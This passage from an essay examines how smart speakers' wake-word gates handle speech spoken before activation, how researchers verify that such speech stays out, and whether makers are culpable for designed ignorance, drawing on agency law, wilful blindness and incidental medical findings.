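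So the feature that does more of its processing on the device can leave the longer-lasting record. Where transcription happens greatly affects who could intercept or copy the words while the software is working, but how long anyone can use them afterwards depends on what the system keeps.

Transcripts of everything said near a device would take up very little space. If people say 10,000 words a day near it, at about six bytes a word, a year of transcripts comes to roughly 22 megabytes, less than a few photographs take up on many phones. Software could search that text almost instantly. A year of audio from the same conversations, at three hours a day, would take up about 126 gigabytes. A maker that advertises "no audio stored" could therefore still keep the transcripts, which are much smaller and easier to search.

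A device that transcribed a household continuously and never connected to the internet would protect its owners well against the company, but it would not protect the man if his partner or a visitor asked it what he had told her last Tuesday. Sant and colleagues raised this problem about their household memory, which transcribes only when somebody presses a button. If a device never stops transcribing, every resident and guest depends on whatever limits the software places on who can ask.

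### Four designs compared

The table shows how four designs would handle the man's sentence about his heart medicine, spoken twenty seconds before anyone says a wake word, if each design works as its maker describes.

| Design | What happens to the sentence | What the assistant can come to know | What the company can come to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake word only | New sound overwrites it in the buffer | Requests, and speech caught by a pre-roll, a false activation or follow-up listening | Much the same, if its servers handle requests, plus when people use the device |
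| Wake word plus sound alerts | The same, unless a chosen sound occurs at that moment and the device saves a clip | All of the above, and that an alarm sounded, glass broke or somebody coughed | All of the above, and any alerts or clips that the device sends |
| Continuous local transcription | The device turns it into text | Everything people say within range, for as long as the text lasts | Nothing people say, unless the device sends text, summaries or backups |
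| Continuous cloud transcription | Servers turn it into text | Everything people say within range, for as long as the text lasts | Everything, unless the company has shut itself out of the servers or deletes the text at once |

The company's column changes most between the last two rows, while the assistant's column stays the same. Someone who mainly fears advertisers, reviewers or a data breach has good reason to prefer local transcription. But local transcription doesn't change whether the assistant could warn the man's doctor or reveal his secret to a guest. If knowing about the medicine creates any duty, moving the recogniser from a data centre to the kitchen doesn't remove it. The move may leave the software as the only party outside the conversation that could act on that duty, since nobody at the company would know about the medicine.

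Going from the first row to the second adds far less than going from the second to the third. A detector for the sound of a smoke alarm cannot represent heart medicine, however long it listens. But more detectors can be added, and some, such as one for crying or shouting, would give the device a lot of information about how people in a home treat each other without transcribing a word.

One device can also belong to more than one row. Google's Nest Hub Max is a smart display that waits for "Hey Google", and its owner can also set its camera to work as a Nest Cam, Google's home security camera. With recording on, Google keeps the camera's video and audio for a period that depends on the subscription, such as 5, 10, 30 or 60 days. The voice assistant could be in standby and ignore the man's sentence, as Google describes, while the camera in the same device recorded it for his daughter to play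 back.

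## How anyone can check that unactivated speech stays out

If a man mentions his heart medicine twenty seconds before saying the wake word, he can't tell by looking at the speaker whether it overwrites his sentence or sends it to a server. He has to trust the manufacturer's claim that it overwrites the sentence. Better evidence would have to show that the speaker now overwrites what it hears before the wake word, that it will still do so after the next software update, and that people outside the company could tell if it stopped.

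### Watching what leaves the house

A tester can start by watching the speaker's internet traffic when nobody has addressed the device. Speakers encrypt what they send, so the tester can see only the amount of traffic, its timing and its destination. *Privacy across the boundary* (2026), for example, lists Google's Nest Audio as encrypting everything it transmits. Encryption stops strangers from reading a household's recordings, but it also stops the household from seeing what its own speaker sends.

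For their experiments with television dialogue, Dubois and colleagues had to work out how much traffic indicates a recording. They logged each speaker's traffic for a week with nothing playing, then asked it a short question, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", at least 135 times. They put the threshold halfway between the highest idle peak and the lowest peak that followed a question. For the Echo Dot these were about 8.9 and 15.5 kilobytes a second, so a peak above 12.2 counted as audio. The method failed on Apple's HomePod, whose traffic sometimes reached 146 kilobytes a second when idle and sometimes peaked at only 7 after a question.

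*LeakyPick* describes a device costing less than $40 that runs this kind of test in an ordinary home. The device plays sounds and words, preferably while everybody is out, and checks whether any other device's network traffic changes. It detected audio transmissions from eight products with 94 percent accuracy. It could reveal a microphone the owner didn't know about, or one that an update had turned back on.

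The test assumes that a device sends audio immediately, so it doesn't cover devices that store recordings. The team made this assumption because many cheap household devices have little storage. That is reasonable for audio, but a day's conversation, at 10,000 words, takes up only about 60,000 bytes as text. *LeakyPick* reports that idle Alexa devices send a small burst of data every 20 seconds, or 4,320 bursts a day. A speaker that could transcribe speech could send the whole day's conversation by adding only 14 bytes to each burst, and a test that looks for sudden increases would probably miss it.

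These experiments found no maker doing this. Network tests are good at catching a fault that sends audio, which is the more likely problem, but they are much weaker against a company or attacker trying to avoid detection.

### Logs and lights

An account's voice history can prove that the company has a recording but can't rule out unlisted ones, because the company decides what to list. When Dubois and colleagues compared Amazon's and Google's histories with their camera footage, they found four activations that had lit up a speaker but did not appear in its history. In three of the four, the network traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio. The company may have stored this audio without listing it, or received it and stored nothing, and the owner couldn't tell which from the history. The team considered four cases too few to suggest a significant risk of secret recording.

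A log is still worth checking. In 2026 an owner of Meta's glasses found conversations in the Meta AI app that the glasses had recorded without the wake phrase. But a log can reveal a recording only after it is made, and only people with access to the account can check it.

An indicator light, if it works, immediately warns everyone in the room. De Vaere and Perrig (2023) note in *Hey Kimya, Is My Smart Speaker Spying on Me?* that Amazon requires devices to have a hardware-based control to turn the microphone on and off. For the light, it requires only "a dedicated microphone status indicator" and sets no further security rules. If ordinary software controls the light, an attacker who takes over that software may be able to record with the light off. Ramesh, Hadi and colleagues (2022) report in *TickTock* that attackers have done this with laptop webcams.

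Wiring the light to the microphone's power supply would prevent this on a webcam, which is off most of the time. It wouldn't help on a smart speaker, where the microphone has power all day and the light would never go out. A useful light would have to depend on whether sound is getting past the gate.

### Muting and unplugging

Some mute buttons cut the microphone's power, which works whatever the software does. Others only signal the software to ignore the sound, so they are only as trustworthy as the software. The owner can't tell which kind a device has by looking at the button or its light.

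Ramesh and colleagues built a probe that can sometimes tell whether a microphone is on. A digital microphone needs a regular electrical pulse, called a clock signal, to turn sound into numbers. Cables and connectors leak a faint electromagnetic trace of this signal. The probe picks up the trace from outside the case, so malicious software can't hide it. It worked on 27 of 30 laptops but on only 21 of 40 other devices, including phones, tablets and smart speakers.

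Smart speakers are hard to check with the probe. Four of the eight tested kept the clock signal running when they were not recording, probably because a plugged-in device has little need to save power. The probe also registers a microphone as recording whether the device saves the sound or discards it. It therefore can't distinguish a speaker in standby from one that is eavesdropping, although it could confirm that a mute button works on a model that stops the clock when it isn't recording.

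Some people take their own precautions instead of waiting for proof that unactivated speech stays out. Alorini, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unplug, Mute, Avoid*, asked 16 smart speaker users in Saudi Arabia to keep privacy diaries and mark on maps of their homes where they felt exposed, then interviewed them. Many muted their speakers or unplugged them during sensitive conversations. One woman unplugged hers because she "didn't trust the mute button". About half the participants had checked logs or adjusted settings. The rest didn't know how or found the settings frustrating, and one complained of having too many choices.

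The study had 16 participants, too few to establish how common these habits are. It does show that people look for a control whose effect they can understand, such as pulling the plug. But unplugging the speaker stops the wake word from working, as muting does, so the household can't use either one to learn what the speaker does in standby.

### A microphone that has to be opened

Do, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security*, try to make the microphone's state as easy to understand as a piece of tape over a webcam. They want to protect people from attackers who take over a speaker remotely and from its maker, which they describe as "honest but curious", meaning a company that stays within the law but has strong reasons to collect data. They assume that no attacker has physical access to the speaker.

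One approach has three principles. People should turn a sensor on by physically moving something, they should be able to see whether it is on, and it should turn off when they stop using it. Candid Mic applies this approach to smart speakers. It is a wireless microphone with no battery, in a case that opens like a clam. Light-sensitive cells in the base power the electronics in the lid through wires in the hinge, and closing the case visibly breaks the connection. A magenta patch turns green when it receives power. Candid Mic meets the third principle only partly, because it stays on if the owner forgets to close it.

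The evidence that this increases trust comes from an earlier experiment in *Powering for Privacy* (Do, Arora and colleagues, 2023) with 16 people who had privacy concerns about smart speakers. They rated how confident they were that a muted microphone could not pick up their speech. The median rating was 5 for Candid Mic and 2.5 for the mute button on an Echo Dot, and 14 participants rated Candid Mic higher. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Amazon, because the researchers didn't tell participants that the Echo has an internal hardware switch for its microphone.

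The experiment also gives a reason not to treat trust as proof. The prototype worked only at certain angles and in steady light, so the team staged part of the demonstration. A researcher behind a one-way mirror watched people open and close the case, a hidden microphone picked up their requests, and a concealed battery powered the coloured patch. Most participants trusted the case more than the Echo, although the case did not control the microphone that recorded them.

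Some participants suspected hidden circuits. The 2026 paper also acknowledges this problem, giving the example of a concealed capacitor that stores enough charge to keep the microphone running after the case closes. Exposed wires make cheating harder, but somebody still has to take a few units apart to check for hidden parts. The paper suggests that one company could make the microphone and another the speaker, so that the microphone's maker would gain nothing from collecting speech.

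Candid Mic also has no wake word, so it can't be used hands-free. It shows that a household can have good evidence that a microphone is off, but it is harder to check a microphone that has to stay on to listen for a wake word.

### A gate that erases old sound

De Vaere and Perrig keep the microphone on and restrict what software can do with the sound. Their open-source system, Kimya, runs on a cheap low-power chip and uses the chip's security features to control which memory other programs can reach. While the detector is reading the microphone, it can't reach the network or any memory outside a closed area that Kimya regularly erases.

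That area contains two buffers and some working memory for the detector. New sound goes into one buffer at a time. In the prototype, Kimya erases the older buffer and the working memory every second, then switches the buffers. The detector can copy sound from the buffers into its working memory but not back, so it can't preserve a sentence by copying it back and forth. De Vaere and Perrig prove that nothing in this area can be more than two seconds old. The man's sentence would have disappeared about eighteen seconds before the wake word.

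When the detector reports a wake word, Kimya turns on a light that no other program can control. The assistant's software can use the sound only after that, for five seconds at a time, and it needs another notification to continue. A smart speaker needs this kind of light because it comes on when the assistant's software gets access to sound.

Kimya also blocks less obvious leaks. For instance, a detector could send a message out of the closed area by running slightly longer for a one than for a zero. Kimya prevents this by making each run last a time set in advance. The detector gave identical results with and without Kimya, and the typical extra delay was less than one and a half milliseconds.

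Outside auditors would have much less to examine, because the protected part of the prototype takes up 17 kilobytes of program memory, compared with 156 for the rest of the software. A certification body could check that part once, and makers could reuse it in many products. The household would still have to trust whoever supplied the chip and installed Kimya on it.

However, Kimya doesn't restrict which words open the gate. De Vaere and Perrig give the example of an attacker who writes a detector for "password", and one for "medicine" would work just as well. The light would come on each time, but people might not see it or might assume it was an ordinary false activation. An attacker could also keep the gate open ten seconds longer than necessary after each genuine request. At 18 requests a day, that would capture three extra minutes of sound daily, and people would probably blame a slow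 device.

Publishing the detector would help with the choice of words, because testers could run it on a computer and feed it recordings of every word in a dictionary, far faster than *LeakyPick* could test words on an Echo Dot through a loudspeaker. Reading the detector wouldn't be enough, because a trained network is a long list of numbers (10,454 in Kimya's prototype), and none of them is labelled with a word such as "medicine". Testers would also need to know that the speaker in the kitchen was running the detector they had tested.

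### Proving which software is running

A device can use a process called attestation to prove what software it is running. In the strongest version, a separate security module inside the device measures the software and signs the result with a secret key that the rest of the device can't read. Many household devices don't have such a module.

*SCAtt-man* (Surminski, Niesler and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to check a speaker's software using audible tones exchanged with a phone. The owner presses a button on the speaker and disconnects it from the internet. The phone then plays a random number as a series of tones. The speaker combines this number with the contents of its memory to calculate a short code, which it plays back. The phone checks that the code matches the approved software and arrived on time.

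Each step blocks a way of cheating. The random number stops the speaker from replaying an old answer. The time limit makes it hard for altered software to work out what the approved software would have answered. Disconnecting the speaker stops it from getting the answer from another computer. The owner can also hear that the sound is coming from the right device.

The team tested this on a simple smart speaker they had built themselves. In ten runs they changed the web address where it sent speech for transcription, and in fifty they changed nothing. The check gave the right result all sixty times. Most of the 20 people who tried it said they would use such a feature, but participants tended to click through the instructions without following them, which made the check fail.

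Even a perfect check of this kind proves only that the software matched an approved version when the check ran. If the approved version sends too much speech to the maker, the phone will still show a green screen. Surminski and colleagues argue that an attacker can't predict when the owner will run the check and so can't restore the original software in time. But a maker can distribute a new version the next day without hiding it, because it can approve that version itself.

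### When an update changes the gate

Updates are the hardest part of the problem because households need them to fix security holes, and they can also make a detector better at rejecting "Alex". But whoever can send an update can also lower the detection threshold, lengthen the pre-roll, or add a speech recogniser that runs in standby, so a speaker that passed every test may work differently after an update. Dubois and colleagues warn that an update can also invalidate the test, since it may change a device's normal traffic and make the old traffic thresholds useless.

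The table compares three ways to limit this.

| Remedy | What it would prevent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hardware: nobody can rewrite the gate after the device leaves the factory | Anyone widening the gate remotely | The gate may have a fault from the start, which the maker can't repair |
| A public log of software versions: the maker publishes a permanent record of every version, and devices run only those | The maker or an attacker secretly giving one household different software | The maker may openly release a bad version to everybody |
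| Owner approval: changes to the gate need the owner's agreement | Changes the owner hasn't been told about | The owner may agree without understanding, or refuse an important repair |

Fixed hardware gives the strongest assurance about the future, but a maker that built the whole detector this way could never improve it or add a wake word. Kimya suggests using fixed hardware only for the small part that erases sound and controls the light, and leaving the detector open to updates. An update could then change which words open the gate, but it couldn't make the device keep older sound or open the gate without a notification.

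A public log would make outside audits more useful, because auditors could examine the same version that households receive. It would need to be paired with attestation, because the log alone would show what the maker published but not what a particular speaker was running. It would also have to include settings. In the *SCAtt-man* test, changing an address without changing the program would have sent the household's requests to somebody else.

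Owner approval is the easiest remedy to understand and probably the weakest by itself. It works only if the speaker remains useful after the owner says no. In 2025, Amazon withdrew its option to keep recordings at home, and customers could not choose to keep it. The owner may also want a change that other people in the house would refuse. The daughter who set up her father's speaker might approve a cough detector, for example, and he might not find out.

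These remedies work best together. A fixed gate limits what an update can do, a log lets outsiders examine the update, and approval gives the household a chance to act on what the outsiders find. But all three apply only to the device. Once speech has reached the maker's servers, the maker can change how it uses that speech without updating the device.

### What thirty quiet days can show

Suppose the household runs a network test for 30 days and finds no unexplained transmission. This doesn't show that the rate is zero, but a statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives an upper limit. If unexplained transmissions happen independently at a constant average rate of *λ* a day, the chance of seeing none in 30 days is $e^{-30\lambda}$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean month at least 5 percent of the time is

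$$e^{-30\lambda}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{30}\approx\frac{3}{30}=0.1$$

So at 95 percent confidence, the speaker sends something unexplained less often than about once every ten days. The rule is named for the 3 in the numerator, which is the same for any length of test.

A limit of one false activation in ten days is not very reassuring. The evidence in the Alexa lawsuit implies that a typical device has about 2.4 false activations a month, or 0.08 a day, which is below that limit. At that rate, a speaker would have no false activations in 30 days about 9 percent of the time, so a month without one can't rule out even the ordinary rate of mistakes.

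Running the test for longer lowers the limit, but slowly. To bring it down to one transmission a year, the household would need to go three years without detecting a transmission. Alternatively, 1,000 households could each run the test for a month. If none of them detected a transmission, the limit would fall to one in 10,000 days of use. Combining results this way works only if all the speakers run the same software, and an update partway through would mean starting again.

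The calculation also assumes that the test detects every transmission. If it detects only half, the limit for the single household doubles to one transmission every five days. A month with no detected transmissions sets no limit on those the test can't detect, such as a few bytes of text hidden in routine traffic. It also doesn't rule out that the device has stored speech and will send it later.

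The assumption of a constant rate may also fail. Software that sent speech only after detecting the word "medicine" would easily pass in a home where nobody was ill. Waiting longer would not help that household much, and its members would learn more by spending an afternoon playing recorded conversations about health near the speaker and watching what it sent.

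## Whether an assistant may choose not to hear

Suppose a maker could prove that its speaker overwrote the audio of a man talking about his heart medicine, and that nobody outside the kitchen learned what he said. If he later had a heart attack, his daughter might still point out that the assistant had a speech recogniser and the maker had chosen not to run it until somebody said the wake word. The maker could truthfully answer that the assistant didn't know what he had said, but it didn't know only because the maker had designed it that way.

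Ignorance usually excuses people, but less clearly when they are to blame for being ignorant. Smith (1983) distinguishes the earlier "benighting act", which leaves a person ignorant, from the wrong they later do unknowingly. Culpable ignorance doesn't excuse the later wrong on the conservative view, partly excuses it on the moderate view, and fully excuses it on the liberal view. For a home assistant, the earlier act is the decision to put a gate between the microphone and the recogniser. The three views disagree only about cases where the earlier act was wrong, so a maker with good enough reasons for the gate doesn't need to choose between them.

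### Having reason to know

Courts distinguish between knowing a fact and having reason to know it. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) gives the example of Dora, an estate agent who notices small piles of sawdust around a house. She knows this is a sign of termites but doesn't check further because she doesn't want to delay the sale. Dora has reason to know about the termites. She wouldn't have reason to know if she had never looked at the house, though a court might say she *should* have known if she had a duty to inspect it.

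A reviewer who reads "I've stopped taking my heart medicine" in a transcript actually knows that somebody said it. A company might have reason to know that a user had stopped if its records contained signs such as a request to cancel every pill reminder followed by a question about chest pain. But if the user says it twenty seconds before the wake word, the detector outputs only "no wake word", which gives the company no information about the user's health. Whether the company should have known depends on whether it had a duty to find out. A company that sells a speaker for music and timers has probably not taken on that duty, while one that sells an emergency service may have.

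A court can also treat a company as knowing facts that none of its managers ever learned. The rule appears in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute. An agent acts for another person or company, called the principal. If the agent knows or has reason to know a fact material to the agent's duties, the law treats the principal as knowing it in dealings with third parties.

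In another of DeMott's examples, an art collector's agent buys land for her, knowing somebody else has an unrecorded claim on it. He keeps quiet because he wants his commission. The collector takes the land subject to the claim, just as if he had told her. DeMott argues that imputation is partly a response to agents who keep quiet because they think the principal would rather not know. Imputation also covers what the agent has reason to know, since otherwise agents would benefit from avoiding the facts.

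This rule doesn't apply directly to software. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, writes that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent. Chopra and White are more willing to treat a program's knowledge as its principal's. If a court followed them, it would also have to decide whose agent the assistant was. If the assistant acted for the daughter who set it up, the court could impute to her knowledge of medicine her father had never mentioned to her. The maker is a more natural principal, but the father's medicine is hardly material to setting a timer.

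The rule on forgetting fits the buffer better. A principal is not responsible for a fact that the agent once knew but has forgotten by the time it matters. So even if the speaker knew about the medicine for a few seconds, the maker would not be responsible for that knowledge after the sentence was overwritten. DeMott warns that people find it convenient to forget bad facts, and prefers the approach of courts that presume an agent still remembers what he learned recently. A similar presumption would make sense when a maker says it has deleted a transcript, because the maker can check its own storage and the household can't.

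### Wilful blindness and a gate for everyone

*A framework for blaming willful ignorance*, a review by Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan of how people assign blame, defines wilful ignorance as the deliberate avoidance of knowledge. A wake-word gate could easily meet that definition. The legal test, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011, reproduced on FindLaw), is much narrower.

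Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied everything except the cosmetic features of a fryer made by the French firm SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. The lawyer found none, and Pentalpha began selling the fryers to an American company. When SEB sued, Pentalpha said it hadn't known about the patent.

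The Court ruled against Pentalpha by eight votes to one. It held that wilful blindness can stand in for knowledge if the defendant

1. believed there was a high probability that a fact existed, and
2. took deliberate actions to avoid learning that fact.

Indifference to a known risk is not enough. The Court wanted to exclude people who were only reckless or negligent.

A gate that treats all speech alike seems to fail the first condition. Suppose, with invented figures, that on any given day somebody in one home in 10,000 mentions having stopped an important medicine. A maker with speakers in 100 million homes can be practically certain that this happens in thousands of them every day. But the probability for the man's kitchen is only one in 10,000, and the maker has no reason to suspect that it is higher there. Pentalpha, by contrast, was copying a particular fryer and had good reason to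 think that SEB had patented it.

The daughter could reply that the relevant fact is the general one, that many people near these speakers are in danger. But the maker already knows that, and her real objection is that it doesn't look for the individuals who are.

It is less clear whether a gate meets the second condition. Designing one is deliberate, and one of its purposes is to keep the maker from learning what people say. But the Court inferred Pentalpha's intentions because it could see no reason for misleading the lawyer except to deny knowledge later. A gate also saves power and protects privacy, so a court couldn't as easily draw the same inference.

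Other decisions by the same maker could meet both conditions. Sarch's *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019) describes a chief executive who suspects that employees have faked emissions tests. Advisers offer to investigate, but the executive cancels the inquiry and orders them never to mention it again. A maker would be in a similar position if someone there suspected a problem and then acted to avoid confirming it. For example, engineers might report that an update was probably recording private conversations, and a manager might stop them from checking. Or a manager might believe that a particular batch of recordings contained assaults and tell reviewers to stop reporting them.

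A filter that discarded any speech about violence would raise a different problem, because the software would have to recognise the topic before discarding the speech. A wake-word gate does not identify what people are talking about.

Even people who suspect something may have good reasons not to ask. Luban (1999), in *Contrived Ignorance*, describes how defence lawyers avoid asking their clients "Did you do it?" and instead ask what evidence the police have. Justice Kennedy, dissenting in *Global-Tech*, questioned whether a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying is as guilty as one who knowingly presents false testimony, and suggested that the answer may depend on the person's reasons for remaining blind. Hellman's *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) argues that contrived ignorance is culpable only if the decision to stay ignorant was unjustified. A drug courier who avoids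 looking in the suitcase fails this test, but a doctor who treats a patient's pain without investigating whether she is lying may pass.

This seems a better moral test for a gate than the Court's, because it directly assesses whether the gate is worth having. The Court's test can show only that the maker didn't, in effect, know about the man, not that the maker was right not to look.

### Genetic data that nobody has searched

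Medical researchers face a similar choice when they sequence a volunteer's genome to study one disease. The data may also show that the volunteer is at risk of another. Many ethicists think researchers should report a serious, treatable risk if they find it by chance, but fewer think they have to search for one.

Gliwa and Berkman don't accept a general duty to look for secondary findings, but they think one could arise once the benefits to volunteers have grown, the burden on researchers has fallen, and volunteers are unlikely to get the information elsewhere. Koplin, Savulescu and Vears (2020) discuss this earlier argument in *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings*. They reach a similar conclusion from the duty of easy rescue, which requires people to help when the burden on them is small and bearable and the benefit to someone else is large.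 They concede that searching a genome may still be too burdensome to qualify, since it takes extra analysis and counselling.

Koplin and colleagues mainly argue against the idea that we must rescue people we come across but needn't look for them. They imagine a person walking near a river who hears a call for help. People have drowned there recently, but local troublemakers have also shouted for help as a prank, so the chance that anyone is in danger is about 50 percent. The walker can find out by taking a short walk to a bridge. Koplin and colleagues think the walker obviously has to go and look. They would say the same at much lower odds if looking were as easy as pressing a button. By one estimate, 1.7 percent of people, or about one in 60, carry a harmful variant in a standard list of 56 genes, and they think a researcher who could check by pressing a button should press it.

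By this reasoning, a home assistant's stored recordings are more troublesome than its buffer. A company that keeps a year of somebody's transcripts could search them for signs of danger with almost no effort, so it can't keep claiming that looking is too hard. It could avoid the duty by not keeping the transcripts. Garrett, whom Koplin and colleagues criticise, recommends something similar for genetics. He thinks researchers should often design studies to turn up fewer unexpected findings, and leave screening to the health system.

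Koplin and colleagues answer with the example of a lifeguard who is too tired to save a drowning child. Anybody else on the beach should still go in, even though the lifeguard had the greater duty. By the same logic, a maker couldn't excuse itself just by saying that doctors and the police are responsible for people in danger. But the example doesn't show that the gate is wrong, because the beachgoer has already seen the child, whereas a gate prevents the maker from seeing anyone in particular.

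### The lungs at the edge of a heart scan

Heart scans are an even closer parallel, because doctors argued about how much of their existing data to look at. In computed tomography (CT), a computer builds pictures from X-ray measurements, which for a heart scan also cover much of the surrounding chest. The computer can use the same raw data to show the heart alone or a wider view that includes more of the lungs. *The Malaysian consensus statement on utilisation of cardiac CT* notes that the wider view exposes the patient to no extra radiation.

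*Incidental Non-cardiac Findings in Cardiovascular Imaging* (Macmillan and Williams, 2018) reports that the narrow view shows 14 percent of the lungs' volume, compared with 54 percent for the wide view. Of the lung nodules visible in the wide view, 80 percent don't appear in the narrow one.

In 2011 the journal *Radiology* published opposing articles on whether to look beyond the heart when reading a heart scan, which Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology* summarised. James Earls argued for the widest possible view, although he acknowledged that 99 percent of the nodules found this way are harmless. Charles White thought it equally justifiable to look only at the heart, because follow-up tests cost money and carry risks. In a survey of specialists, 68 percent used the full view and 32 percent a limited one. The cardiologist Matthew Budoff went further than White, arguing in AuntMinnieEurope's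 *Most extracardiac incidentals are better left unfound* (2011) that finding such nodules generally does more harm than good.

Health Imaging's *Study seeks to settle clash between cards, rads on extracardiac CCTA findings* reports evidence for both sides, since doctors who used the limited view missed several serious diagnoses, while the broad view led to more follow-up tests.

Opinion has since moved towards Earls. According to Macmillan and Williams, doctors now generally think they should assess every organ in the images, because ignoring one would deny patients a say in what to do about any problem there. Guidelines from 2017 also cut the cost of follow-up by more than half by raising the size at which a nodule needs another scan from 4 to 6 millimetres, which is much like raising a detector's threshold. Doctors could examine more of each image because they had become better at disregarding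 unimportant findings.

Radiologists also increasingly look for heart disease on chest scans taken for other reasons. *Early detection of cardiovascular disease in chest population screening* lists several medical bodies that recommend reporting calcium in the heart's arteries when it shows up on such scans. Software can find it in old images, but how best to use the results is still an open question, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ACCEL Lite* (2026). In a randomised project at Stanford, software searched chest scans from 2014 to 2019. When the team told patients and their doctors about the calcium, 44 of 86 patients had a statin prescription within six months, compared with 6 of 87 who received usual care. The project didn't establish whether this prevented heart attacks, but it showed that the old scans contained unread information that doctors would have acted on.

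### Why a kitchen is not a scan

If the speech in the buffer were like the lungs in a heart scan, makers would have a growing duty to transcribe it as recognisers became easier to run. I don't think the comparison extends that far, mainly because of who receives the information.

A patient with a nodule usually doesn't know about it until the doctor tells them, but the man in the kitchen already knows that he has stopped taking his medicine. Hearing it from a speaker would tell him nothing new, so the information is useful only if it goes to somebody else, such as his daughter or his doctor, whom he may have chosen not to tell.

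A false alarm also burdens different people in the two cases. The walker by the river wastes a few minutes if the shout was a prank. Koplin and colleagues weigh the burden on the rescuer against the benefit to the person in need, and deal with possible harm to volunteers by first asking whether a finding is worth reporting. In a home, checking a possible threat takes little effort from the company, but it may mean that a stranger listens to a family's argument or that the police come to the door.

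Patients agree to a scan, and doctors owe them care. *Medics should plan ahead for incidental findings* (Check Hayden, 2013) reports a US bioethics commission's advice that doctors and researchers should discuss with people beforehand how they will handle unexpected findings. A maker could do this with the person who sets up the speaker, but that wouldn't cover a guest who arrives a year later. Richardson's view of medical research, as Koplin and colleagues describe it, is more useful for thinking about guests. On this view, researchers owe volunteers some help because the volunteers have relaxed their privacy, and wider screening than the study needs would usually deepen the intrusion. A guest hasn't relaxed their privacy, so this reason for owing help doesn't apply to them.

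Finally, a radiologist does not change a patient's lungs by examining them, but people who think a device understands them may hold back things they would otherwise say.

### Reasons for a gate, and a cry for help

That change in what people say is probably the best reason for gating. A man who is thinking of giving up his medicine may need to tell his partner before he is ready to tell a doctor. If he suspects that the device will report him, he may tell nobody, and then neither his partner nor the device can help. Households mostly can't check at present what a device does with their speech. If they could, a critic could argue persuasively that people talk freely under smoke alarms, and that a device that reacted only to emergencies would frighten nobody.

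A second reason not to listen is that guests haven't agreed to it. A guest who collapsed would presumably want the speaker to call an ambulance, just as doctors assume that an unconscious patient wants treatment. But that assumption justifies only the rescue, not transcribing the guest all evening in case one becomes necessary, and still less keeping the transcript.

The third reason is that assistants would accuse innocent people by mistake. Suppose people say about 1,000 sentences a day near each of 100 million speakers, and the software wrongly detects a threat of violence in one sentence in ten million. That would produce 10,000 false accusations a day. Jokes, television dramas and football matches would cause many of them. The assistant could avoid such mistakes by asking aloud whether anybody needs help before it contacts anyone. But if the threat was real, a violent man might learn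 from the question that somebody had tried to get help, and he could simply answer no.

The case against gating is clearest when a man has fallen on the kitchen floor and shouts "Help!" without saying the wake word, perhaps because he is confused or expects his partner to hear. The speaker is two metres away and belongs to a system that could easily recognise the word "help", but the detector registers only that he didn't say "Alexa". It would be grotesque to tell his family afterwards that he should have used the wake word.

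The best answer to missed calls for help is another trigger, not constant transcription. Some smart speakers already respond to smoke alarms and breaking glass, and a small detector could similarly listen for a shout of "help". It would sometimes react to "Help me with the dishes", so the speaker should first ask whether the person is all right. The household would have to turn the detector on, so people could decide for themselves how many false alarms they would tolerate.

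No list of triggers would include a quiet remark about heart pills, and some people will come to harm because the assistant didn't pick up what they said. A defender of gating has to accept that, and I think rightly, since the alternative is a recogniser that transcribes every home to help a few people, often against their wishes. The case for gating is weaker for a short list of unmistakable emergencies. If a maker has a reliable detector for them and leaves it out to save money or avoid responsibility, rather than to protect privacy, the assistant's ignorance is harder to excuse.

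### Speech that gets through anyway

These arguments concern speech that the gate keeps out. After a false activation or an overlong pre-roll, the assistant may already have the words. The maker then has four main options.

| Option | What the assistant does | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard it | Deletes the sound, the transcript and anything drawn from them | Nobody can use or reveal the words later | A plea for help disappears too, and nobody in the room learns of the mistake |
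| Tell the household | Announces that it recorded something by mistake | People can object, check or move the speaker | The notice may reach the wrong person |
| Use it only in an emergency | Acts if the words suggest immediate danger, and otherwise deletes them | It may save a life | Software has to interpret the words before deleting them |
| Treat it like anything else heard | Answers, remembers and personalises as usual | The assistant may be more helpful | People lose control of words they never addressed to it |

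The first two work well together if the notice leaves out the content. If the device announces "I recorded four seconds by mistake and deleted them," everyone in the kitchen, including a guest, learns what happened. But a message to the account holder's phone with a transcript attached would reveal to the daughter exactly what her father had kept from her. A small drawback of the announcements is that people who get several a month may find them irritating. They would also learn how often the device makes mistakes, which its maker may not want.

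If an assistant may use what it hears before activation only in an emergency, it needs a strict definition of an emergency. Gliwa and Berkman's conditions are a reasonable start, and they count against acting on the man's sentence. Stopping heart medicine can be dangerous, but his doctor may have told him to stop, and his partner already knows and can ask him. By acting, the assistant would help little and might tell somebody else.

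### The heart medicine again

If the man spoke twenty seconds before the wake word, the assistant has nothing to discard or report, so none of the four options applies. The only question is whether the maker was justified in building the gate, and by the arguments above, the maker was.

If someone finishes a sentence half a second before the wake word, the length of the pre-roll, the audio kept from just before the wake word, determines how much of that sentence is captured. A long pre-roll may put the whole sentence into the transcript of a timer request. Checks for false activations won't catch this, because the activation was genuine. The software has to separate the words before the wake word from the request and delete those it doesn't need, which for a timer is all of them.

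An assistant sometimes needs words spoken before the wake word. Suppose a man tells his partner something and she says, "Hey Google, is that dangerous?" His sentence is now part of her question. The assistant can use it to reply, since she already knows what he said. But that doesn't entitle the assistant to store the fact in long-term memory, where it might come up when his daughter visits.

A man may set off the device by accident when he tells someone, "Alex, I've stopped taking the heart pills." If the server rejects "Alex" as the wake word, the company should delete what it received, as European regulators generally expect, and the device should say that it recorded something. If the server accepts "Alex", the language model may still detect that the man was talking to somebody else. It should then stay silent and store nothing. Replying with advice about his heart would at least reveal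 that the device had heard him, but anyone nearby would hear the advice too.

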